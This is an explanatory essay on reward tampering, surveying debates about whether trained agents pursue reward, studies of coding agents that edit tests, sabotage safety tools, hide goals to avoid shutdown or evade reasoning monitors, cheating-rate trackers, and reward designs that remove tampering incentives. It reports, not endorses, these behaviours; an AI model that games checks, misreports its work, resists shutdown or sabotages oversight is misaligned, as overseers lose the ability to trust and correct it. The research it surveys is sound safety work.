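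Turner's objection bears on Cohen's assumption about hypotheses, because forming the right hypothesis about reward does not by itself lead anyone to act on it. A person can work out that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still decide never to take it. Cohen's video game example is meant to connect the hypothesis to action. An agent that does well at hundreds of unfamiliar games, by finding out what earns reward in each and then doing it, behaves like a reward maximiser in those games whatever its deeper aims. But a player who loves games might do just as well and refuse to take points by cheating. Only games in which cheating is possible and goes unpunished would distinguish that player from a reward maximiser.

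Some of the dispute arises because "maximising reward" is ambiguous. Turner reports challenging the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a workshop for claiming that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. A commenter suggested that Bengio meant only that training searches for policies with high reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting policies aim at reward. These two claims are compatible, but Turner thought Bengio had meant that the policies themselves aim at reward.

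Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay on the same page, holds that being trained doesn't by definition make a model pursue reward, but that many trained models may turn out to do so. This seems right, so anyone who argues that a given agent will tamper has to show that the way it plans or was trained makes it choose actions for their reward.

### What the agent does after tampering

An agent that has secured the maximum reward might just stop. The maze agent did nothing useful once it had reached its blue tile, and nobody in the simulation could switch it off. On this view, successful tampering is a nuisance that gets fixed, because the room gets dirty while the robot sits under its cloth, and someone notices and repairs the robot.

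An agent that maximises the sum of future rewards has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it would lose those rewards. Suppose a tampering agent receives 1 per step and faces a 1% chance of shutdown after each step. With discount factor γ, its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ) if there were no danger of shutdown. At γ = 0.9, these are 9.2 and 10, so removing the danger is worth less than one step's reward. At γ = 0.999, they are about 91 and 1,000, so removing it is worth about 909. Since the agent's reward per step is already at the maximum, preventing shutdown is the only way left to increase its return.

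Cohen says that an agent would act even to cut its chance of missing out on a million years of maximum reward from one in a million to one in ten million. If failure means losing all million years, that improvement is worth 0.9 years of reward. The agent would even have a reason to guard its camera against comets. Cohen adds that people are reluctant to use a lot of energy, but that it is unclear how to build this reluctance into an agent.

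One of Cohen's interviewers objected that it would be easier for the agent to rewrite its own code than to build a defence against comets. Cohen replied that setting a memory cell to its maximum would not be enough, because the agent would still predict that people would shut it down the next day. He also thought an agent already almost certain of its reward would avoid tinkering with its own computer, in case the change went wrong.

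For the same reason, he considers small-scale tampering a poor strategy. If people noticed, they would switch the agent off. An agent that could foresee this might therefore work honestly until it could resist them, so its good behaviour under close supervision would be weak evidence that it is harmless.

In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive if people deployed a capable enough agent of this kind. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this could happen because the agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

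This conclusion assumes much more than that an agent will tamper. It also assumes that the agent cares about the very distant future, can distinguish tiny differences in probability, and can defeat the people who oppose it. An agent whose training has only reinforced one button press meets none of these conditions, and nothing in its training would lead it to defend the button.

Even a planner might stop protecting itself, depending on what it changed. Suppose it rewrites its reward function to return the maximum for every state, then uses that function to judge its plans. If it counts every future state, including those in which it is switched off, all plans look equally good and it has no reason to protect itself. But if it counts only the rewards it receives while running, shutdown is still a loss, so it will act to prevent being switched off.

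An agent may also take control of its reward process without pursuing reward. Turner quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who says that an AI would probably want to control the reward button so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values in ways it would not endorse. The trash-collecting agent's seizure of the button would look the same to an observer as a reward maximiser's, but afterwards the agent would leave the button alone and go back to collecting trash.

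## What trained AI systems have done

The cleaning robot has to fetch a cloth before it can interfere with its reward, but many AI systems that write software can interfere with theirs from the start. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run commands on a computer. Developers usually train and evaluate it by running tests on the programs it writes, and its reward or score depends on how many tests pass. The tests and scoring files are often in the same workspace as the program, so the access an agent needs to do its job may also let it rewrite the tests.

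Reward tampering has become a practical concern for AI developers and evaluators. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers have begun to encounter reward hacking when training language models on software tasks. It adds that evaluators increasingly have to consider loopholes too, since a model may have learned to exploit them during training.

### Editing a test or fooling it

A coding agent is tampering with its tests if it edits them so that a wrong program passes, and gaming them if it writes a program that contains only the expected answers to the known tests.

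*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code answers or edit the visible tests. The study looked for cheating with hidden tests, language models that judged the agents' work, and a detector for edits to the test files. Only the detector singles out tampering, because a program can fail a hidden test after either kind of cheating. The language models caught unambiguous cases very well, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated openly in some runs.

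Other tests cover a wider range of shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 leading models tasks in which they could skip a check, infer an answer from nearby information, or tamper with functions that affected the evaluation. Only the last changes the grader, so a single cheating rate can cover very different behaviour. The flaws are common enough that *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) could sort past incidents into eight recurring patterns.

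Tampering shows different things about an agent depending on the setting. When training rewards tampering, an experiment shows what training can teach. In an ordinary evaluation, the agent learns nothing from its score, so any tampering comes from habits or aims it already has. When the experimenter suggests tampering, the result mainly shows that the agent can do it.

### Training that rewards exploits

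*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid et al., 2024) tested whether a model rewarded for small exploits would go on to larger ones. The researchers trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks it could game. In an early task, it could earn reward by agreeing with a user's political views, and in a later one by altering a checklist so that unfinished work appeared complete. The last task, which they kept out of training, let the model edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

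After training on the full series of tasks, the model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those, it also changed the tests that could have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials, which suggests a true rate below about 0.003%. Training on the series therefore probably made this at least 45 times more common, though still rare. When the researchers retrained the model not to game the early tasks, it tampered less but didn't stop.

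The researchers designed each task as a step towards tampering, so these numbers don't measure how often ordinary training would have the same effect. The model is also more than two years old. But the result shows that a model can learn to exploit one part of a task and then, without further training, alter a different part of its reward process.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* describes an experiment in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, did three kinds of task and graded their own answers. When these grades determined the reward, the models could raise it just by giving themselves higher grades, and they learned to do so without becoming more accurate. The effect was particularly large for summaries, where the right grade is hard to determine. When the grades no longer affected the reward, the models inflated them less but were still overconfident.

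The researchers had each model grade itself, so the models could raise their reward without having to discover anything or break into a file. A model that grades itself will sometimes give a high grade by chance, and training can reinforce that from the start. The experiment is good evidence that models trained this way will learn to give themselves high grades, but it doesn't show that these models understood where their reward came from.

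Models with the same access to a grader can differ greatly in how soon they begin to exploit it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. During reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. When they trained models on written examples of hacking instead, the GPT-OSS family carried it over much more readily.

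Training on written examples can also lead to more serious behaviour. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model on hacks that did little harm, then gave it tasks in which hacking required causing serious harm and evading oversight. The training raised its rate of successful hacking on these tasks from 28% to 78%. The model was already fairly willing to hack before the training, and the researchers note that it may have recognised the tasks as tests.

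### From cheating to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how misconduct spreads under more realistic conditions. They started with a model that had learned to predict text but not yet to be an assistant. They taught it about some exploits, through either extra training documents or its instructions. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its products, choosing tasks where the exploits worked. Some of the exploits altered the testing machinery, while others gained undeserved passes without altering it.

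The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. They also ran six evaluations of other misconduct, and misconduct scores on all six began to rise at about the point where the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. The scores did not rise in a comparison run where the researchers penalised cheating on the same tasks, so practice at coding can't explain the change by itself.

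Researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat to help write code for their own safety study, including a tool for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, and its tools were on average only 65% as effective as those of a model that had not learned to cheat. When they asked it about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hiding harmful ones. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* gives an example in which the model planned to conceal its goal of hacking Anthropic's servers because admitting it would lead to shutdown.

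Anthropic's researchers tried a standard remedy, training the model further on human preferences about conversations. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in programming work, so someone who tested it only by chatting with it would have missed the problem.

Another remedy had a larger effect. During training, the researchers added a line to the model's instructions telling it that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. According to The Decoder, strict warnings against cheating led to more misconduct.

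The researchers propose that a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions also learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules, and then breaks others. A model with permission to cheat can earn the same reward without learning this. The experiment supports that explanation well, because the instructions changed while the tasks and the available exploits stayed the same. The result would be harder to explain if the misconduct came only from practice at fooling graders. But permission doesn't fix the grader, and a model trained this way may do the intended task no better.

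The study is limited as evidence about ordinary training because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits in advance and selected tasks on which they would work. A model that had to find the exploits itself might cheat later or not at all. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that further Anthropic research, published in August 2026, again found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misalignment.

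### Cheating when no reward follows

Released models also cheat in evaluations, where their scores aren't used to train them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task. METR, a research organisation, found this while measuring what the models could do.

The rate of cheating depended heavily on the tasks. OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 39 of 128 runs (about 30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (about 0.7%) on a larger set made up mostly of software tasks. METR suggested that this was because agents could see the whole scoring function in the research tasks, but usually couldn't in the others. An agent that reads the scoring function can work out which exploits would succeed, though reading it isn't itself tampering. The comparison is rough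 because the two sets also differed in other ways.

An agent also has a reason to cheat when it can't complete a task honestly. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment with four leading models on a simple sorting task, under 24 combinations of threats, difficulty and instructions. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests, sometimes when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Rogero (2026) reviews recent evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* and likewise concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when easier paths are blocked.

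This matches Ring and Orseau's calculation about the delusion box, in which an agent that earns little reward without the box needs less confidence that the box will work before trying it. The language models needn't have calculated this. Their training may simply have rewarded them for finding another way to finish when the obvious one failed, which is usually useful in programming.

### Cheating rates in late 2026

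On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company founded by AI safety researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, announced a public tracker of such behaviour (Gray Swan, 2026). Researchers and customers can use it to compare models from different developers. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, including some that it ranks.

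Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
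|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A model that cheated a fifth of the time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would average 0.8%, so a few more runs could change such a figure noticeably. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably rank it against models with similar scores. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by chance variation between runs.

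According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts as cheating tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The overall figures therefore don't show how much of each model's cheating involved the scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report this. The deletion did free the space, so any measurement of it would have been accurate. This makes the case closer to reward gaming, or to a harmful side effect, than to tampering.

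The low score may reflect better training, but if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.8%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, TheZvi's commentary on OpenAI's safety report, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Nobody has shown that suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour in Gray Swan's tests.

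A second measure, CheatBench, gives higher rates. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released it in October 2026, and it covers shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives cheating rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Grok on both measures, which is some evidence of a real difference between them. But its rate on CheatBench is more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's test, so the measured rate also depends on the test.

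There is less evidence about everyday use. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, mostly from users. A language model sorted them into categories that can overlap, labelling 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave. The collection suggests that users report tampering with tests outside formal evaluations, but much less often than they report agents doing more than asked.

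### The effect on measures of ability

Cheating also makes it harder to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

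Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks. It completes eight honestly, cheats on six and fails six. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators leave out the runs where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks are longer than the model's time horizon by the first count, but within it by the other two.

None of these choices measures the model's real ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underrate the model. Leaving the run out favours a model that cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, because this removes its likely failures from the count. To measure real ability, evaluators would have to repeat the task without the loophole.

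### When the experimenter invites it

Instructions can influence cheating as much as the loophole itself. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* describes four scenarios in which the rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task's wording. In an EleutherAI experiment, Qwen models learned to hack faster when the instructions told them to look for hacks. Such an experiment can show which exploits a model is able to carry out, but it provides little evidence of what the model would do without being asked.

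Experimenters may sometimes invite cheating by accident. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. The instructions said the test would measure the model's own ability, but a chess engine was available. The model used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not disclose its use of the engine in its final output.

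Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its own ability, so he added a definition that told the model to rely on its own knowledge and reasoning. With this definition, the model played five games without using the engine and lost them all. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that these five would be the only games of the 25 without the engine would be one in 53,130. Five games are too few to estimate a precise rate, and the true rate of engine use with the definition could still be as high as about 45%.

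The wording clearly changed the model's behaviour, and many of the original 20 games may have involved a misunderstanding. The model's failure to mention the engine looks suspicious but is also consistent with a misunderstanding, since a player who thinks a tool is allowed may see no reason to mention it. Alternatively, the definition may have made the model realise that someone would check. The model never changed how the game was scored, so using the engine was at most a way to exploit the test.

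A clear prohibition doesn't always prevent hacking. The agents with the impossible sorting task sometimes hacked the tests even after the researchers had forbidden it. They had no honest way to succeed, whereas the chess player could play a fair game, even if it lost.

### What the evidence shows about motive

Some models cheated even though they could tell the intended task from the measured one. When METR asked models about their cheating, they showed that they knew it went against users' intentions, and they disavowed it. OpenAI's o3 answered "no" all ten times when METR asked whether its cheating fitted what the user wanted. The agents given the impossible sorting task often acknowledged that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failure.

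Some agents have focused on the grader itself. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to understand an automated scorer rather than to steal answers.

Pursuing a high score in an evaluation is still different from pursuing reward. Turner's objection implies that a model that cheats may want reward, but it may instead have the goal of making the tests pass, or a habit of trying anything that has worked before. Evaluations give no reward, so a model that cheats in one is either mistaken about its situation or acting on something other than a wish for reward.

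Researchers could separate these explanations by letting an agent choose between editing a file that changes whether the tests pass and one that changes only the reward recorded in training. An agent that wanted reward would edit the second. The last task in Denison and colleagues' study comes closest to this test. The model could edit its reward directly, and did so in about one trial in 730. That is weak evidence for a general desire for reward, but it shows that the behaviour can appear without direct training.

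The sabotage that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is also hard to explain as a pursuit of reward, because the model gained no reward by weakening the detection tool. It may have been acting to protect its future cheating, or it may have learned to act like an untrustworthy system. The effect of permission to cheat favours the second explanation, because a model pursuing only reward would have had much the same reason to weaken the tool with or without permission.

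A model's account of its reasons can help, but it may be incomplete or false. The model in that study planned to lie about its goals. Newer models may be harder to monitor, since OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade such monitors because doing so can be the most efficient way to earn reward.

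## Designing rewards the agent gains nothing by altering

Developers can reduce the reward for cheating without knowing why a model cheats, sometimes just by changing how they add up the reward. The cleaning robot that spills dirt received 1 for each piece it removed and lost nothing for each piece it dropped, so five spills raised its 20-step total from 10 to 15. If the program also subtracts 1 for each piece dropped, the total with five spills is 10, the same as for cleaning without spilling. If the robot empties its whole bin at step 11, it loses 10 and has time to pick up only nine more pieces, so its total is 9.

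### Paying for net change

This rule pays the robot for the net change in the amount of dirt. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied a more general version, potential-based shaping, as a way to give an agent extra rewards for progress so that it learns faster. The designers assign each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. A move from s to s′ then adds the following to the agent's ordinary reward:

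F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted additions sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), because the terms in between cancel. Two routes of the same length between the same two states therefore receive the same total addition, regardless of what the agent does and undoes along the way.

For the cleaning robot, let the potential be minus the number of pieces on the floor, and let γ = 0.9. Dropping a piece on a clean floor adds 0.9 × (−1) − 0 = −0.9 to the reward. Removing it one step later adds 0.9 × 0 − (−1) = 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting and exactly cancels the loss from the spill.

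Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the bonus F to a reward function leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities are. They also proved that any bonus of a different form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and reward function. For tasks that end, the first result requires all final states to have the same potential, usually zero. Otherwise the bonus also rewards the agent for finishing in a state with high potential.

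The spilling robot's new reward relies on that exception. The robot has no other reward for cleaning, so it cleans only because it still has the reward it earned for a cleaner floor when the episode ends. If the designers set the final potential to zero whatever the state of the floor, every policy would earn the same total from the shaping terms, and the robot would need a separate reward for cleaning.

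The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the original reward was right. If tampering was the best policy before shaping, it still is afterwards. In the ten-step example where the program sends a reward of minus the number of pieces in the picture, covering the camera earns 45 more than cleaning. A potential computed from the same picture would add 10 to both totals and leave the difference at 45. Designers have to change what the agent maximises to remove the gain from tampering.

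### Judging plans by the present reward function

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now, even if a plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in 2007 while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ^R_t) over later times t, so it counts the rewards that each future reward function will give. Under the new design it maximises

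Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ^R_k)

The parameter now has the index k, so the current reward function scores every future state. This removes the path by which an action could change a later reward function and, through it, a later reward. Suppose the cleaning robot considers rewriting its program to return 1,000 for every picture. It judges the plan with its current program, which gives the resulting dirty floor a low score.

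Such an agent may still change its plans when its reward function changes. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, take them out to make room for diamonds. Researchers call this time-inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by how each plans for it.

A TI-considering agent ("TI" for time-inconsistency) expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function it has at the time. Correcting that function would turn those actions against the agent's present aims, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. This incentive follows the path A_1 → Θ^R_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3, where the present function computes the last reward. In the grid, the initial function rewards rocks, so this agent collects rocks and avoids both the parameter tiles and the user. Avoiding the user counts as tampering,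 even though the agent isn't trying to inflate its reward.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, so it has no incentive to preserve or change that function. On the grid, the agent sets off to collect rocks, but the user is directly in its path and corrects it as it passes, so it gathers diamonds as intended. This outcome depends on the user being in its path, because the agent also has no incentive to make a detour to be corrected.

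Designers who mainly fear accidental damage to the reward function may prefer a TI-considering agent, while those who expect to correct it should prefer a TI-ignoring one. The choice of learning algorithm may already determine which kind they get. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action it actually takes next, are naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

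### Three assumptions

These results hold for the TI-ignoring agent only if the reward function is private and state-based. For the TI-considering agent, the function must also be uninformative. Otherwise, the agent may have reasons to influence the function besides preserving it.

A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so it isn't private if others can read it. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Similarly, if a delivery company served only robots whose programs rewarded punctuality, a robot might rewrite its program to get deliveries, even if it judged the plan by its current reward function.

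A reward function is state-based if the reward for a given time depends on the state at that time and not on which reward function is in use then. Designers could break this condition while trying to prevent tampering. Suppose they subtract 1 from the reward at every step where the reward program differs from a saved copy. The agent would then lose reward whenever the designers corrected the program, so it would have a reason to stop them.

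A reward function is uninformative if it provides no extra information about how the state will change. It can be informative when a user who knows where tomorrow's guests will be raises the reward for cleaning that room, because the robot can then infer where to expect dirt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a TI-considering agent might alter its reward function just to learn from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent has no such motive if it plans as if it won't see later reward functions.

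Everitt and colleagues accept that many real systems won't fully satisfy these assumptions. A household robot's owner can read its settings and treat it differently because of them, so its reward function is not strictly private. The assumptions are most useful as a checklist.

### Learning what the designers want

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but doesn't plan for them. An alternative agent expects to learn more about its task and plans for this, but can't choose what it will learn. Stuart Armstrong and others call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues analyse two ways to build one.

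In direct learning, the agent maximises the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ^R_*), without knowing the fixed parameter Θ^R_*. It treats what the user says or does as evidence about that parameter. The reward no longer depends on a reward function that the agent could change, so the agent can't raise its reward by changing one. The user's data can affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. If the data meet conditions like the three above, the agent's only motive for influencing them is to make them more informative.

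On the grid, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, those corrections would not change the agent's estimate.

The weak point is how the agent interprets the data. The designers have to specify how likely each piece of data is under each goal they might have, and the agent can't check these probabilities against experience because it never observes the intended reward. Suppose it considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be the goal, then steps on a tile that changes a setting in favour of rocks. With a correct model, the agent attributes the change to its own step and still gives rocks a 50% probability. If the designers instead model every change as a message from a user who is right 90% of the time, that probability rises to 90%.

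A counterfactual agent avoids having to specify this. It works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises the reward given by that function. The designers choose a safe policy that should have little influence on the user. In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent following the safe policy would go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can infer that the function would then have rewarded diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Its actual changes to the reward function cannot affect the hypothetical one, so they can affect its reward only by informing its later actions. This requires the three assumptions and a correction process that the agent can learn and that works the same way in the real and hypothetical cases.

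Both kinds of agent can prepare for several possible goals, which may make them more careful about side effects. But their interest in information could be harmful, for instance if an agent forcefully interrogated the user. A direct learner also ignores corrections it judges uninformative, and a counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

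Everitt and colleagues suggest making such an agent TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process. It could then plan for corrections, but it would have no reason to stop the user from replacing the learning process with one that always returns the current reward function.

### Rewarding histories and beliefs

The designs above protect the reward function but not its inputs. A robot that judges plans by its present program can still gain by covering the camera if the program scores pictures. One way to remove this gain is to base the reward on the whole history of observations and actions:

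R_t = R(O_1, A_1, …, O_t, A_t; Θ^R_t)

An action can still affect the reward through the camera, but the reward function can now withhold reward when the agent's actions led to a false picture. On the grid with fake diamonds, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, then moves right, and then stops. That route puts the real diamond in the goal area, and an agent that leaves it to visit the tile that adds fake diamonds gets no reward.

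A suitable history-based reward function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably does the task, even if the plan's actions depend on observations. But designers who could write down that plan would usually find it easier to program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function has to reward success by routes nobody listed, and then it may again reward the agent for a false picture of a clean floor. History-based rewards also can't prevent an agent from replacing the reward function, since the old function can't penalise anything after it is replaced. To prevent both false pictures and replacement, designers could have the agent evaluate every plan with its present history-based function.

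Bill Hibbard's proposal of 2012 was to base the reward on the agent's beliefs, B_t, instead of its observations:

R_t = R(B_t; Θ^R)

An observation then affects the reward only by changing what the agent believes. An agent that remembers putting up fake diamonds has no reason to believe they are real.

This makes the predictive model, which turns observations into beliefs, another thing to protect. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first format would then reward the agent for a dirty floor. A TI-considering agent therefore has a reason to preserve its predictive model, or to match any change in the model with a change in the reward function. A TI-ignoring agent has no motive to influence later models if the reward function is fixed and the model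 is private.

Even then, the reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs must include what matters for the task. If the agent's model is a neural network, "the floor is clean" may not correspond to any number that designers can find. A model trained only to predict observations need not keep track of dirt that no future picture could reveal. In the grid, the model must keep track of the real diamond to predict what the agent will see, because the agent begins with a clear view and can restore that view by trying to add a fifth fake. Everitt and colleagues conclude that some belief-based reward function would make the agent collect the real diamond.

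A belief can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can specify any task that a belief-based reward can. Beliefs are shorter than histories, and they contain what the agent uses to plan. Experiments are still needed to determine which kind of reward is easier to build.

### Ruling out actions by their expected reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping ordinary reward signals but restricting the actions an agent may take. Their agent uses rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function u, which gives the true value of each state. It makes two predictions for any state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r there, allowing for anything it has done to its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that the state's true value is r, given what the agent believes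 about u. It may take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every possible reward,

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

An agent learning chess might receive rewards of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. It doesn't yet know which positions win, so it gives each of the three values a probability of one third. If it modified its sensor to always report 1, it would be certain of observing 1, but would still give the position only a one-third chance of being worth 1. Because these two predictions differ, the agent isn't allowed to modify the sensor.

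Within these limits, the expected value of an action a becomes

V(a) = Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's formula for valuing actions. The agent chooses actions by how valuable it currently believes the resulting states to be. Without the restriction, it would value actions exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does.

The agent can still learn from its rewards, because the restriction applies only to what it expects beforehand. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing some should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

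This method doesn't require a list of forbidden actions, which is a large advantage over penalties such as the one Metoyer used for a known reset button. But the two predictions must agree wherever the sensors are sound, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build beliefs about u that reliably meet this condition. They also assume that at least one permitted action exists and that sensors go wrong only when the agent deliberately interferes with them. Their main analysis covers a single action followed by a single reward. In a learned system, both predictions would contain errors, so requiring them to match exactly could also forbid actions that don't interfere with the sensors.

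### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* tests a design that works with standard neural networks. A supervisor tells the agent how good an action would be, taking its long-term effects into account. The agent needs no foresight of its own, so the designers set the discount factor γ to 0. In ordinary approval learning, the supervisor rates the action the agent takes, and if that action corrupts the rating, training reinforces the action. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and training uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

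Suppose the supervisor gives a rating of 1 for cleaning and 0 for tampering, tampering adds 10 to the next rating, and the agent tampers 10% of the time. In ordinary approval learning, the agent receives 1 after cleaning and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupling, the agent has a 10% chance of tampering whichever action it asks about. Ratings for cleaning therefore average 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and ratings for tampering average 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both averages are too high by the same amount, so cleaning is still rated higher.

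The proof for policy gradient methods follows the same reasoning. Write k for the action the agent asks about, δ(s, k) for the true rating, and c for the corruption. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term is zero because probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others. Separating E[c] from the rest is valid only because the agent draws its two actions independently and the corruption has the same effect on every rating. If tampering added 20 only to ratings of tampering, those ratings would average 2, compared with 1 for cleaning, and training would favour tampering. The second condition would fail in this way if the agent persuaded its supervisor to approve of persuasion.

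The researchers tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where physical registers hold the agent's feedback. Each register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them represents a number. Pushing one block corrupts the next piece of feedback, and pushing the other corrupts all later feedback. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

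The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Returns in the table are calculated from the true rewards.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
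| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on true rewards that it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

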